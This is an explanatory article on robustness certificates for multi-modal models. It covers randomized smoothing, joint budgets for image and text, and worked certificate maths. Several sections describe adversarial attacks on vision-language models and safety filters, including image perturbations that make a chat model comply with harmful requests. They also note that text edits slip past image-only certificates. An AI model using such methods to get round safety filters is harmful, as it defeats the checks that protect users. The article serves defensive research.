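# Why robustness certificates built for single-input models do not carry over to multi-modal models

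## What a robustness certificate promises, and what a second input changes

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model gives the same answer for every version of an input within a stated distance of the original. Researchers developed certificates in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Most of that work concerned models with a single input, usually a photograph, but many models now take several. The road detector in a self-driving car may combine a camera image with a depth image, a program that recognises emotions may use video and sound, and a safety filter may judge a picture together with its accompanying text. Each of these inputs is called a modality, and a model with more than one is called a multi-modal model.

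Most certificates are designed for a weaker attacker than one who can alter every modality at once. Because of how certificates work, some do not apply to such an attack, and others can be adapted to it but then certify very little.

### Small changes that fool a model

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed each pixel value in a photograph by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The change was too small to see, but the image classifier GoogLeNet gave the photograph a different label.

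The effect arises because many small changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies 100,000 pixel values by weights of average size 0.01 and sums the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by only 0.007, each in the direction that increases the total, raises it by 0.007 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 7. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like such sums for the same attack to work. Their attack chooses the direction for each pixel using the gradient, which is the slope of the model's error with respect to that pixel. With larger shifts, it caused one classifier of handwritten digits to mislabel 89.4% of its test images.

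Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the weakness exists before any training. They studied convolutional networks, a common design for image models, with random weights. With probability at least 95%, a single step along the gradient flips the network's answer. For a typical input of d numbers, the step is about 1/√d of the input's length, or on the order of one percent for an image of 10,000 numbers. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. Within those limits, bad training data cannot be the whole explanation for the weakness.

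Any proof about "small" changes needs a way to measure their size, usually one of three norms. If an attacker changes the pixel brightnesses of a three-pixel image from 100, 100 and 100 to 103, 100 and 96, the changes are 3, 0 and −4.

- The l0 norm counts how many values changed: 2.
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change: 4.

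An l0 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels by any amount, while an l-infinity limit lets the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly. The l2 norm is intermediate. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that it can stay small when many pixels change a little, and that none of the three norms matches human perception perfectly. Counting changes, as l0 does, suits text best, since a word is either replaced or not and there is no obvious sense in which it could change by 0.007.

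The budget is the largest change a certificate allows for. With one input and one norm, the set of all changes within the budget is called a ball, even when its shape isn't round.

### Testing a defence and proving one

An empirical defence is one that has held up against the attacks tried on it. Such defences have a poor record. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, then broke seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference, then all thirteen in a batch published between 2018 and 2020. In each round, the attackers adapted their method to the defence they were attacking.

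The main exception is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. It reduced the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier from 89.4% to 17.9% against their own attack. But a low error rate against one attack doesn't rule out a better attack.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet, can change a certified prediction. Most practical certificates are conservative, so a prediction may go uncertified even though it is safe. A missing certificate may therefore mean that an attack exists or only that the proof was too weak, and much of the difficulty with multi-modal models is in telling these two cases apart.

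Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position*, a paper on the gap between certification and security, that a certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label. It does not show that the current label is right or that nobody has already tampered with the input. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for everything, which earns a certificate on every input because its predictions never change, but is useless. They add that an attacker who can read the certificates learns which areas to skip when searching for an input that changes the label. That seems a better reason to keep certificates private than to do without them.

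### Randomized smoothing

Some certification methods follow the possible changes through a network layer by layer, which gives firm guarantees but scales poorly to large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this scaling problem by treating the network as a black box. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a certified defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for its most common form.

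Suppose a model that tells cats from dogs is given a photograph of a cat. The defender makes 1,000 copies and adds fresh random noise to each. The noise shifts every pixel value by an amount drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, say 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The original model, called the base model, labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. Noise this strong hides much of the picture, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base models on noisy images. Later systems often use a separate denoising model to clean up each copy before the base model labels it.

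Suppose the base model labels 900 of the 1,000 noisy copies "cat". The proof requires the vote share, p_A, which is the probability that the model answers "cat" on a random noisy copy. The observed 90% is only an estimate and may be too high by chance. The Clopper–Pearson method (1934) turns the count into a safe lower bound, which is the value of p_A at which 900 or more "cat" votes would occur with probability α. For α = 0.001 the bound is about 0.87, and the rest of the proof uses 0.87 in place of 0.90. In general, the bound is the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters N_A and N − N_A + 1, where N_A is the number of winning votes among N copies. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula for multi-modal models, but divides α by the number of classes because it bounds several labels at once.

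The resulting certificate holds with at least 99.9% probability. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on a rival method with deterministic guarantees, argues that even this small chance of a false certificate rules out smoothing where security is critical. A defender can reduce that chance by choosing a smaller α, but then needs more copies to reach the same bound.

Now suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the photograph. The defender adds the same kind of noise as before, so the noisy copies form the same cloud, shifted by δ. If δ is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The base model is too complicated to analyse, so the proof limits how far the "cat" share could fall using only the model's 0.87 vote share on the clean photograph. It considers every possible base model with that share, including those designed to fail under exactly this attack.

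The worst of these models can be found with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. The likelihood ratio of a noisy copy is its probability after the attack divided by its probability before. The worst model classifies the copies with the lowest ratios as "cat", then moves to higher ratios until the copies' probabilities before the attack add up to its clean vote share. This choice gives "cat" the smallest possible share of the vote after the attack.

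Suppose, for example, that only three noisy copies are possible. Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the clean input and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on the attacked input, so the ratios of attacked to clean probability are 0.67, 1 and 3. If the clean vote share for "cat" is 0.9, the worst model answers "cat" on the copies with ratios 0.67 and 1 and "dog" on the third. Its "cat" share under attack is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. No model with a clean share of 0.9 can have a lower share under attack, so 0.7 is the worst-case bound. This is still a majority, so the prediction does not change.

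With Gaussian noise the ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ, so the worst model divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Cohen and colleagues worked out its vote share under attack:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the l2 size of the perturbation, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. With two classes, "cat" wins as long as this share stays above one half, which is true for every perturbation smaller than

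R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

For the cat photograph, Φ⁻¹(0.87) is about 1.13, so R is about 0.5 × 1.13 = 0.56. An attack of size 0.3 could lower the "cat" share to about 0.70 at worst, and one of size 0.56 could bring it to a tie. An attack of size 0.56 could change one pixel by 143 of the 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by four or five steps each. With more than two classes, the radius also depends on the runner-up's share p_B, and the formula becomes R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

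Nobody can certify a larger radius than R without knowing more about the base model. For any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base model that has the same vote shares but whose smoothed prediction changes under that perturbation. The region that Gaussian smoothing certifies is therefore exactly an l2 ball.

### What smoothing achieves on one input

Certificates are usually scored by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and that also have a certificate for the stated budget. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Better base models and denoisers have since raised these figures. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports the following certified accuracies on ImageNet for smoothing with an off-the-shelf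 denoiser and classifier.

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

More noise allows a larger radius but lowers accuracy everywhere else. Sun and colleagues reduce this trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image, but they do not remove it.

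The 0% in the upper row is due to the number of copies sampled. Even when all n copies agree, the lower bound on the vote share is only α^(1/n). With α = 0.001 and the 10,000 copies that Sun and colleagues used, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.2σ. For σ = 0.5 that is 1.6, so no image could have reached 2.0 however robust the model was. With 100 copies, the maximum radius drops to 1.5σ. A certified accuracy of zero, including one from a joint certificate, can therefore result from the number of samples alone.

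Using more copies takes longer. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph on one graphics card. The radii are also typically smaller than changes that people cannot see, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. These limits already exist with a single input.

### Several inputs, each with its own budget

Wang and colleagues write the input to a multi-modal model as M = (m_1, m_2, …, m_T), where T is the number of modalities. Each m_i is a list of basic elements, such as the pixels of an image or the frames of a sound recording. They assume an attacker who knows the model completely and can alter all the modalities at the same time. Each modality has its own budget r_i, the maximum number of elements the attacker may add, delete or modify in it.

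If S(m_i, r_i) stands for all the versions of modality i that the attacker can produce within its budget, then the attacker's options for the whole input are

S(M, R) = S(m_1, r_1) × S(m_2, r_2) × … × S(m_T, r_T), with R = (r_1, r_2, …, r_T).

The product set contains every combination of one allowed version from each modality. It is generally not a ball, because the attacker cannot move unused budget from one modality to another. For example, if the budget is two pixels for a picture and three frames for a sound track, the attacker may change two pixels and three frames in one attack, but not five pixels and no frames, even though the total is the same.

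The budgets can have different units. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that judge an image and a text together. The attacker may append up to d tokens (words or pieces of words) to the text and change the image by up to ε in the l2 norm. There is no natural way to convert between tokens and image distance.

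A joint certificate proves that the prediction is the same for every member of the product set. A single-input certificate either allows changes to one modality and holds the others fixed, or comes from a method for models with only one input. Certified accuracy is defined the same way for joint certificates, with the list of budgets in place of the radius. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 test inputs correctly, and the joint certificate for two pixels and three frames covers 60 of those 80, along with ten inputs that the model gets wrong. The certified accuracy at that budget is 60%, because only correctly labeled inputs count.

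That leaves 20 inputs with a correct label and no certificate. For some of them, a successful attack within the budget may exist. For others, the base model may misclassify too many noisy copies, making the vote too close, or the method may have lost part of the guarantee when it was extended from one input to two. Certified accuracy alone does not distinguish these causes.

Joint certificates are still uncommon. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, observes that certification fits most naturally onto single components, such as the part of a model that processes images, and that certifying the whole chain from several inputs to one output remains difficult. The cases that follow test three ways of reusing single-input methods. The first is to certify one modality and assume that the attacker leaves the others alone. Delattre and colleagues describe image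 certificates this way in the slides for their paper, where the guarantee holds while the text stays fixed. The second is to compute a certificate for each modality separately and combine them. The third is to merge all the modalities into a single long input, such as one list of pixels and sound frames, and apply a single-input method to it.

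## Vision-language models certified against image changes only

The simplest way to reuse a single-input method is to certify one modality while holding the others fixed, and this is how models that take an image and text are usually certified. The guarantee is correct for changes to the certified modality, but it may be of very little use against an attacker who changes both inputs.

Suppose a model takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs "safe" as long as a + b is below 1. The clean input is a = b = 0. If b stays at 0, a can take any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1 without changing the output, so a has a certified budget of almost 1. The same is true of b when a stays at 0. Both certificates are correct and neither could be larger. But an attacker who sets both numbers to 0.6 raises the total to 1.2 and changes the output, using about 60% of each budget.

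The certificate for a assumes that b = 0. When b is 0.6, a can rise only to 0.4 before the answer changes. If both inputs have the same limit, a joint certificate can allow just under 0.5 for each. No better method can raise that limit, because the answer changes at a = b = 0.5.

The gap can be much wider. For example, a model might answer "safe" as long as a × b is below 0.01. If a and b both start at 0, changing either one alone keeps the product at 0, so each has an unlimited budget. But changing both to 0.2 gives 0.04 and flips the answer. No general formula can therefore turn two single-input budgets into a joint one, because the joint budget depends on how the model combines its inputs.

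### How the wording of a prompt affects an image certificate

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, can classify an image by comparing it with short descriptions of the possible labels, such as "a picture of a ship". An image encoder turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder does the same for each description. CLIP then picks the label whose description best matches the image. Users can add new labels, or reword the descriptions of old ones, without retraining the model.

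Every new set of descriptions makes a new classifier, which needs its own certificate. To avoid computing each certificate from scratch, Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, first tried to reuse the certificate of a similar prompt, meaning a similar wording for the descriptions. If two prompts lead to different labels on at most a share ζ of the noisy copies, then the vote share under the new prompt is at least p_A − ζ, and the radius is at least σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A − ζ). For the cat photograph with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.87, a disagreement of 1% lowers the radius only from 0.56 to 0.54, but a disagreement of 20% lowers it to 0.22, and one of 37% reduces it to zero.

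Nirala and colleagues found less agreement between similar prompts than they had hoped. They took 80 standard ImageNet prompts, treated 70 as known and 10 as new, and compared the two groups. Even when two prompts had nearly identical text embeddings, with a cosine similarity above 0.98 (1 means the same direction), their vote shares often differed widely. In a test on 500 images, only about 30% had a known prompt that disagreed with the new one on fewer than 1% of noisy copies. An image certificate computed for one harmless prompt is thus a poor guide to the certificate for another, let alone for a prompt that an attacker has picked.

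The method that worked stores the embeddings of all 100,000 noisy copies. These do not depend on the text, so a new prompt only has to be compared with the stored embeddings. This cut the time per image from 67 seconds to 1.44, a speed-up of about 46 times, and gave exactly the same radius, but it needs 205 megabytes of storage per image. A second version replaces the stored embeddings with a fitted Gaussian distribution and runs 137 times faster than the standard method, but it sometimes overstated the radius. Lowering the vote share by 1% removed the overstatements in tests, but there is no proof that it always will.

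Medical vision-language models lose accuracy on noisy images, so few of their predictions can be usefully certified. PromptSmooth (Hussein et al., 2024) improves accuracy under noise by adding a few learned tokens to the text prompt, without changing the model itself. Adapting the text alone worked poorly at high noise levels, so *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar, 2025) extended the method to PromptSmooth++. One variant learns image and text prompts together from a few labelled examples. The other uses no labels and adjusts a small number of weights on the image side for each test input. Both improved certified accuracy over earlier methods on several models and types of medical image.

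"Multimodal" in that title describes the parts of the model that the defender adapts. The defender controls the text tokens and obtains the certificate by adding noise to the image. *SafeMed-R1* (2025), which covers a model that answers questions about medical images, makes the same choice. It defines the smoothed answer as the most common answer over noisy copies of the image, with the question held constant.

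### Certifying the answers of a chat model

Chat models seldom produce exactly the same sentence for two noisy copies of a picture, so if every distinct sentence counted as a label, hardly any label would win a majority. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, use a second language model, which they call an oracle, to sort the answers into classes. The classes are "harmful" and "harmless" for content moderation, and commands such as "move forward" or "open gripper" for a robot. For open questions, the oracle groups answers that have the same meaning.

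The rest is ordinary smoothing. The defender adds noise only to the image, leaves the text prompt unchanged, and counts each class the oracle returns as a vote.

An imperfect oracle complicates this. Seferis and colleagues assume two classes and an oracle that mislabels answers of either class with the same probability ε, below one half. If the lower bound on the share that the oracle reports is q, the lower bound on the true share is

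p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With q = 0.87 and ε = 0.05, p is about 0.91. Errors of this kind move the reported share towards one half, so a defender who doesn't know ε can safely use q in place of p.

However, equal error rates are a strong assumption. An oracle might pass 40% of harmful answers as harmless but never flag a harmless one as harmful. If the model answers harmlessly on only half of the noisy copies, this oracle labels 70% of the answers harmless. The resulting certificate is still valid for the oracle's verdict, but the model's answers may be harmful.

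Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with Gemma 2 as the oracle. They used 40 harmful requests from an earlier attack, in which small changes to an accompanying image made a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the average radius was similar to that of image classifiers. At least one request received no certificate, because the model gave mostly harmful answers to the noisy copies.

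Since each noisy copy requires a whole generated answer, much of the paper concerns how few copies are enough. When most vote shares are above 0.7, the average radius from n copies, as a fraction of the radius from unlimited copies, is roughly

1 − 1.64 · z / √n

where z is about 3.29 for α = 0.001. The formula gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. By this estimate, 100 copies should yield about 56% of the radius from 1,000 and 49% of the radius from 10,000. The measured figures were about 60% and 50%. Certified accuracy suffered less: with 80 to 100 copies it was around 10% lower than with 1,000.

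On four A100 graphics cards, an ordinary answer took about 1.6 seconds. Certification took about the same time with up to about 50 copies, because the cards can process that many at once, but it took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000. The same relation between copies and radius held for Llama 3.2, other noise levels and a second set of images.

These savings make image certificates practical for fairly large models but do not extend them to text. In the content-moderation test, the attacker supplies both the image and the harmful request. The certificate covers small changes to the image only for that exact request, which the attacker can reword. Seferis and colleagues list text changes as future work, noting that text has no direct counterpart to Gaussian noise. Delattre and colleagues have since proved a joint theorem for image and text.

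### Smoothing the features instead of the answer

A vision-language model typically passes its image through an encoder before combining it with the text. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) certify the encoder's output so that several tasks can share one guarantee. They average the embeddings of many noisy copies of the image and prove that this average stays close in direction to the clean embedding.

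The bound requires a score S = ½(1 + c), where c is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the noisy copies and the clean embedding. For any image change of l2 size at most ε, the similarity between the smoothed embedding of the attacked image and the clean embedding is at least

2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1

provided that this number is positive. The formula resembles the one for vote shares because the proof is almost the same, with a score between 0 and 1 in place of a probability. If c = 0.9, then S = 0.95, and with σ = 0.5 a change of size 0.25 leaves a similarity of at least 0.75.

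Standard encoders are too sensitive to noise, so Xia and colleagues add a small denoising network before the encoder and a correcting network after it. At σ = 0.5, these networks raised CLIP's average radius from 0.10 to 0.46, where the radius is the largest change that keeps the similarity above 0.5.

To certify a decision as well as an embedding, the defender must know how far the embedding can turn before another label or caption matches it better. Suppose the image embedding has similarity a_y to the right caption and a_k to a rival, and the two captions have similarity ρ to each other. The right caption stays ahead of this rival as long as the similarity between the clean and attacked image embeddings is above

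γ = √( 1 − (a_y − a_k)² / (2(1 − ρ)) )

All three quantities on the right depend on the text. If S = 0.98, σ = 0.5, a_y = 0.9, a_k = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, then γ is 0.86 and the certified radius is about 0.29. If someone then rewords the rival caption so that a_k = 0.7 and ρ = 0.6, γ rises to 0.97 and the certificate disappears, even though the image and its correct caption are unchanged.

Real captions are often this close together. Xia and colleagues certified image classification on 50 ImageNet classes and caption retrieval on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. With the same encoders and σ = 0.5, they obtained the following certified accuracies.

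| Encoder | Task | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ImageNet classes | 86.7% | 79.0% | 72.6% |
| CLIP | COCO captions | 26.8% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | ImageNet classes | 91.3% | 85.6% | 81.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | COCO captions | 43.9% | 10.5% | 7.1% |

Xia and colleagues attribute the low retrieval figures mainly to captions with overlapping meanings, so the correct caption scores only slightly higher than the others. Classification also benefited from a final layer trained on the relevant classes. In both tasks, the guarantee covers changes of bounded l2 size to the vision encoder's input image. The text embeddings are held constant, and the guarantee does not cover changes to them.

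Xia and colleagues also put their smoothed encoder into complete chat models, but reported only empirical results because they judged a certificate for the whole model too computationally demanding and difficult. Under one strong attack on the image, LLaVA 1.5's accuracy at naming the object rose from 3.8% to 87.2% with the smoothed encoder. The proof does not cover this improvement. The attack could shift every pixel value by up to 16 of 255 steps, which even for an image of only 224 by 224 pixels allows an l2 change of about 24, roughly fifty times CLIP's average certified radius.

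### How much an attacker gains from changing both inputs

An attacker who may change both inputs can choose to change only one, so the best joint attack is at least as strong as the best attack on one input. Experiments can show whether known attacks gain from changing both. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the wrong result the attacker wanted.

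Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, compared attacks on different inputs and built Co-Attack, which coordinates changes to the image and text. Co-Attack improved on earlier attacks across several models and tasks. *VLATTACK* (2023) tested another joint attack on five models and six tasks, including question answering and captioning. This attack outperformed single-input attacks and earlier joint ones.

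Part of the gain in such comparisons may come from a better search method, since the attacks differ in more than the number of inputs they change. An ablation, which removes one part of an attack and keeps the rest, is more informative. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports one for an attack on image and text. Removing either the text changes or the image changes weakened the attack, and so did keeping both but optimising them separately. The last result suggests that the two changes reinforce each other.

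Text changes can also be more dangerous than image changes. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) reports Co-Attack's results by which input the attack changed. The attacker prepared the changes on one retrieval model, ALBEF, and then tried them on another, TCL. When the task was to find the right text for an image, changing only the text succeeded in 9.4% of cases and changing only the image in 4.6%. When the task was to find the right image for a text, the rates were 20.4% for text changes and 11.3% for image changes. These rates are low because attacks lose strength when they move between models. But in both tasks, text changes succeeded more often, and an image certificate would not have covered them.

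Newer joint attacks transfer better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that image-text pairs prepared against CLIP on a retrieval task also fooled ALBEF in 39.07% of cases when it had to decide whether a picture supports a sentence. This was 6.55 percentage points more than the previous best attack. In retrieval, defences that clean up the image, such as JPEG compression, did little against the attack, while defences that repair the text reduced its success the most. The text defences were unrealistically given the words the attacker had changed, but the comparison still suggests that much of the attack's strength came from the text. Joint attacks also don't require access to the model's internals. *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu and Xu, 2026) changed image and text using only the model's predictions, and clearly outperformed earlier attacks on three datasets.

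In Xia and colleagues' experiments, an attack on the image alone cut the unprotected LLaVA 1.5's accuracy at naming objects from 92.4% to 8.2%. The same attack cut its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions only from 54% to 31%. They explain that the model can often work out the answer from the wording of the question. Unchanged text therefore limits the damage from a changed image, and an attacker who can also edit the question may be able to remove that protection.

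These success rates show that a certificate that holds the text fixed does not cover some attacks that work in practice. They do not measure how much certified accuracy a joint certificate would lose, because the attacks may exceed any budget that smoothing can certify.

### When the text can be trusted

If an attacker cannot change the text, the product set contains only image changes, and an image certificate is already a joint certificate. Defenders can argue that many systems meet this condition, and that images are the more common target. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* catalogues 65 studies in detail, and 58 of them involve images or video. These figures count research papers rather than attacks on deployed systems, and the 58 include attacks that change an image and a text together.

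A certificate against image changes alone applies when the defender writes the text and the attacker cannot alter it. A CLIP classifier with a fixed list of labels meets this condition. So does a hospital system that asks the same question about every scan, or a robot that takes commands from an authenticated operator while its camera views a scene others can tamper with. The certificate must also be for the exact text in use. Nirala and colleagues' results show that a defender who improves the wording of a prompt needs to certify it again.

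The condition fails when users type their own questions, when a shop's sellers write their own product captions, or when a system adds text from web pages to its prompt. It fails most clearly for a safety filter that checks an image and a message from the same sender. Delattre and colleagues built a joint certificate for this case.

In a middle case, the attacker can choose among a few known wordings, and the defender can certify the image separately for each one. If the answer is the same for every wording, the smallest radius gives a valid joint certificate, as long as the defender divides the allowed error probability α by the number of wordings. With stored embeddings, this takes little compute for CLIP and a list of 80 prompts.

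Checking every possible change quickly becomes impossible for free text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, an attacker who can replace any one word in a ten-word question can produce about 500,000 versions. With two replacements, there are more than 100 billion.

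## Two continuous inputs under Gaussian noise: a product of balls against one ball

Colour images, depth images and sound recordings all consist of numbers that an attacker can shift by small amounts, and a defender can add Gaussian noise to each of them. This makes these inputs easier to certify together than an image and a text. The most direct method joins the inputs into one list of numbers and smooths the list as if it were a single image.

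However, Gaussian smoothing certifies an l2 ball, while an attacker with a separate budget for each input can choose from a product set. With Gaussian noise, this mismatch does not weaken the joint certificate. Joint certificates are weak for other reasons, some of which a defender can avoid.

### The shape of the product set

Suppose each of two inputs is a single number and the attacker may change each by up to 1. The possible attacks form a square with side length 2, while an l2 ball is a circle. The largest circle inside the square has radius 1 and misses the corners, where the attacker changes both inputs by the full amount. The smallest circle around the square passes through the corners and has radius √2, or about 1.41.

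Longer inputs and other norms behave the same way. For p of at least 1, the l_p norm raises the size of each change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. The l1 norm is therefore the sum of the sizes. An attack that uses every budget in full has total size

(r_1^p + r_2^p + … + r_T^p)^(1/p)

No attack in the product set exceeds this radius, so a ball of this radius contains the whole set. No smaller ball does, even with a different centre, because the product set includes the opposite of every attack, and moving the centre towards one moves it away from the other. Under l0 the counts add up, so the radius is r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T. For the earlier budget of two pixels and three sound frames, the radius is five.

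The l-infinity norm with equal budgets is an exception. If no number in either input may change by more than 0.01, the same limit applies to the joined list, so the product set is itself an l-infinity ball. With budgets of 0.01 and 0.05, the product set is a box with unequal sides, and the smallest l-infinity ball containing it has radius 0.05.

Whether the product set counts as a ball thus depends on how one measures size. For p of at least 1, one can define the size of a joint attack as the largest fraction of any budget that it uses:

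max( ‖δ_1‖_p / r_1, …, ‖δ_T‖_p / r_T )

An attack that uses 0.3 of a budget of 0.5 and 1.8 of a budget of 2 has size 0.9, the larger of 0.6 and 0.9. This measure meets the definition of a norm. It is called a mixed norm because it uses l_p within each input and a maximum across inputs. The product set is exactly its ball of radius 1. (The l0 count is not strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count the same, so this statement does not extend to it.)

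Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, proved a rule that works with any norm. If no class score can change by more than L per unit of distance, the top class stays on top for every attack smaller than the gap between the two highest scores, divided by 2L. The rule can therefore handle a product set in principle, but it requires a useful value of L, which is difficult to find for an ordinary neural network and simple to find for one smoothed with Gaussian noise.

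### The joint certificate

Suppose the defender adds noise with standard deviation σ_1 to every number in the first input and σ_2 to every number in the second. Dividing each input by its own σ turns this into noise with standard deviation 1 everywhere. Cohen and colleagues' formula for a single input then applies to the rescaled list. In that list, an attack that changes the two inputs by δ_1 and δ_2 has length

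√( ‖δ_1‖₂² / σ_1² + ‖δ_2‖₂² / σ_2² )

To get the worst-case bound, one subtracts this length from Φ⁻¹(p_A) and applies Φ to the result. The length is greatest when the attacker uses both budgets in full. If p_A is above one half, the winning label therefore keeps its majority across the whole product set as long as

r_1² / σ_1² + r_2² / σ_2² < Φ⁻¹(p_A)²

Each further input adds one more term to the left side.

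Eiras and colleagues proved a more general version with a separate σ for every number in the input, and they credit two 2020 papers with similar results. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) shows that rescaling also works for other kinds of noise, as long as a single-input certificate exists for that noise.

If p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5 for both inputs, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33, so an attacker who changes only one input cannot flip the prediction with a change smaller than 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. If both inputs have the same budget, the joint certificate allows 1.16/√2 = 0.82 for each. With T such inputs, it allows 1.16/√T for each, which is 0.58 when T = 4.

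Quoting 1.16 for both inputs at once would be wrong, because an attack of that size on each has a rescaled length of 3.29. Such an attack could reduce the winning label's vote share from 99% to 17%.

As with a single input, nobody can raise the 0.82 without knowing more about the base model. Eiras and colleagues mention earlier work that used such knowledge to get larger certificates, but without a simple formula.

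The drop from 1.16 to 0.82 also understates the practical loss, because it assumes the same vote share in both cases. A defender who certifies only the first input can leave the second without noise, so the base model will usually label more copies correctly. If noise on the second input lowers the vote share from 0.99 to 0.97, the joint budget falls from 0.82 to 0.66 for each input.

### Why the extra volume does not matter

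The ball enclosing a product set can have a far larger volume than the set. For two inputs of 10,000 numbers each with equal l2 budgets, the product set fills about 0.8% of its enclosing ball. This share shrinks roughly as √(2/(πD)), where D is how many numbers each input has.

A certificate for the ball therefore covers many attacks that the attacker is not allowed to make. Covering them does not weaken the certificate, because none of them is worse than the worst allowed attack. Under Gaussian noise, the worst-case bound depends only on the attack's rescaled length, and no attack in the ball is longer than the one that uses both budgets in full, which is in the product set. So the lowest vote share is the same over both sets.

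For two continuous inputs with Gaussian noise, a single norm captures the joint worst case if the defender first divides each input by its own σ. Delattre and colleagues warn that collapsing different kinds of perturbation into a single norm fails to capture the joint worst case. This is true of the inputs they study, one of which is text.

The ball can even fit a joint attack better than a single-input attack, as in the earlier example of a model that answers "safe" while a + b is below 1. Starting from a = b = 0, the nearest point where the answer changes is a = b = 0.5, at a distance of 0.71. With enough noisy copies, Gaussian smoothing certifies a ball of that radius, whatever the noise level. Split equally, this radius allows a change of 0.71/√2 = 0.5 in each input, which is the true joint limit. For changes to a alone, smoothing still certifies only 0.71, although a could rise to 1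 before the answer changes.

### What chaining loses

A defender who has only single-input formulas can still get a valid joint certificate by chaining them. The first step bounds the vote share after the attacker has changed the first input. The second step treats that bound as if it were a clean vote share and asks how far a change to the second input could lower it. With Gaussian noise, the first step subtracts r_1/σ_1 from Φ⁻¹(p_A) and the second subtracts r_2/σ_2, so the condition becomes

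r_1 / σ_1 + r_2 / σ_2 < Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Chaining adds the ratios themselves, whereas the joint certificate adds their squares. With p_A = 0.99, equal budgets and σ = 0.5 for both inputs, chaining certifies a radius of 0.58 for each input, compared with 0.82 under the joint certificate. The following table gives the largest second budget that each method allows for a given first budget.

| Budget for input 1 | Input 2, joint certificate | Input 2, chaining |
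|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

Chaining gives a loose bound because it assumes a different worst-case model at each step. The model that loses the most votes when the first input changes has a decision boundary perpendicular to that change, so its output doesn't depend on the second input. The model that loses the most votes when the second input changes depends only on that input, so no single model is the worst case for both steps. With a budget of 0.58 for each input, chaining guarantees a vote share of only 50%, which is a tie, while the joint formula guarantees at least 75%.

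The gap between the methods grows with the number of inputs, since chaining certifies 1.16/T for each of T equal inputs, while the joint certificate gives 1.16/√T. The gap nearly disappears when one ratio is much larger than the other. If the ratios are 1 and 0.1, the joint length is 1.005 and the chained sum is 1.1.

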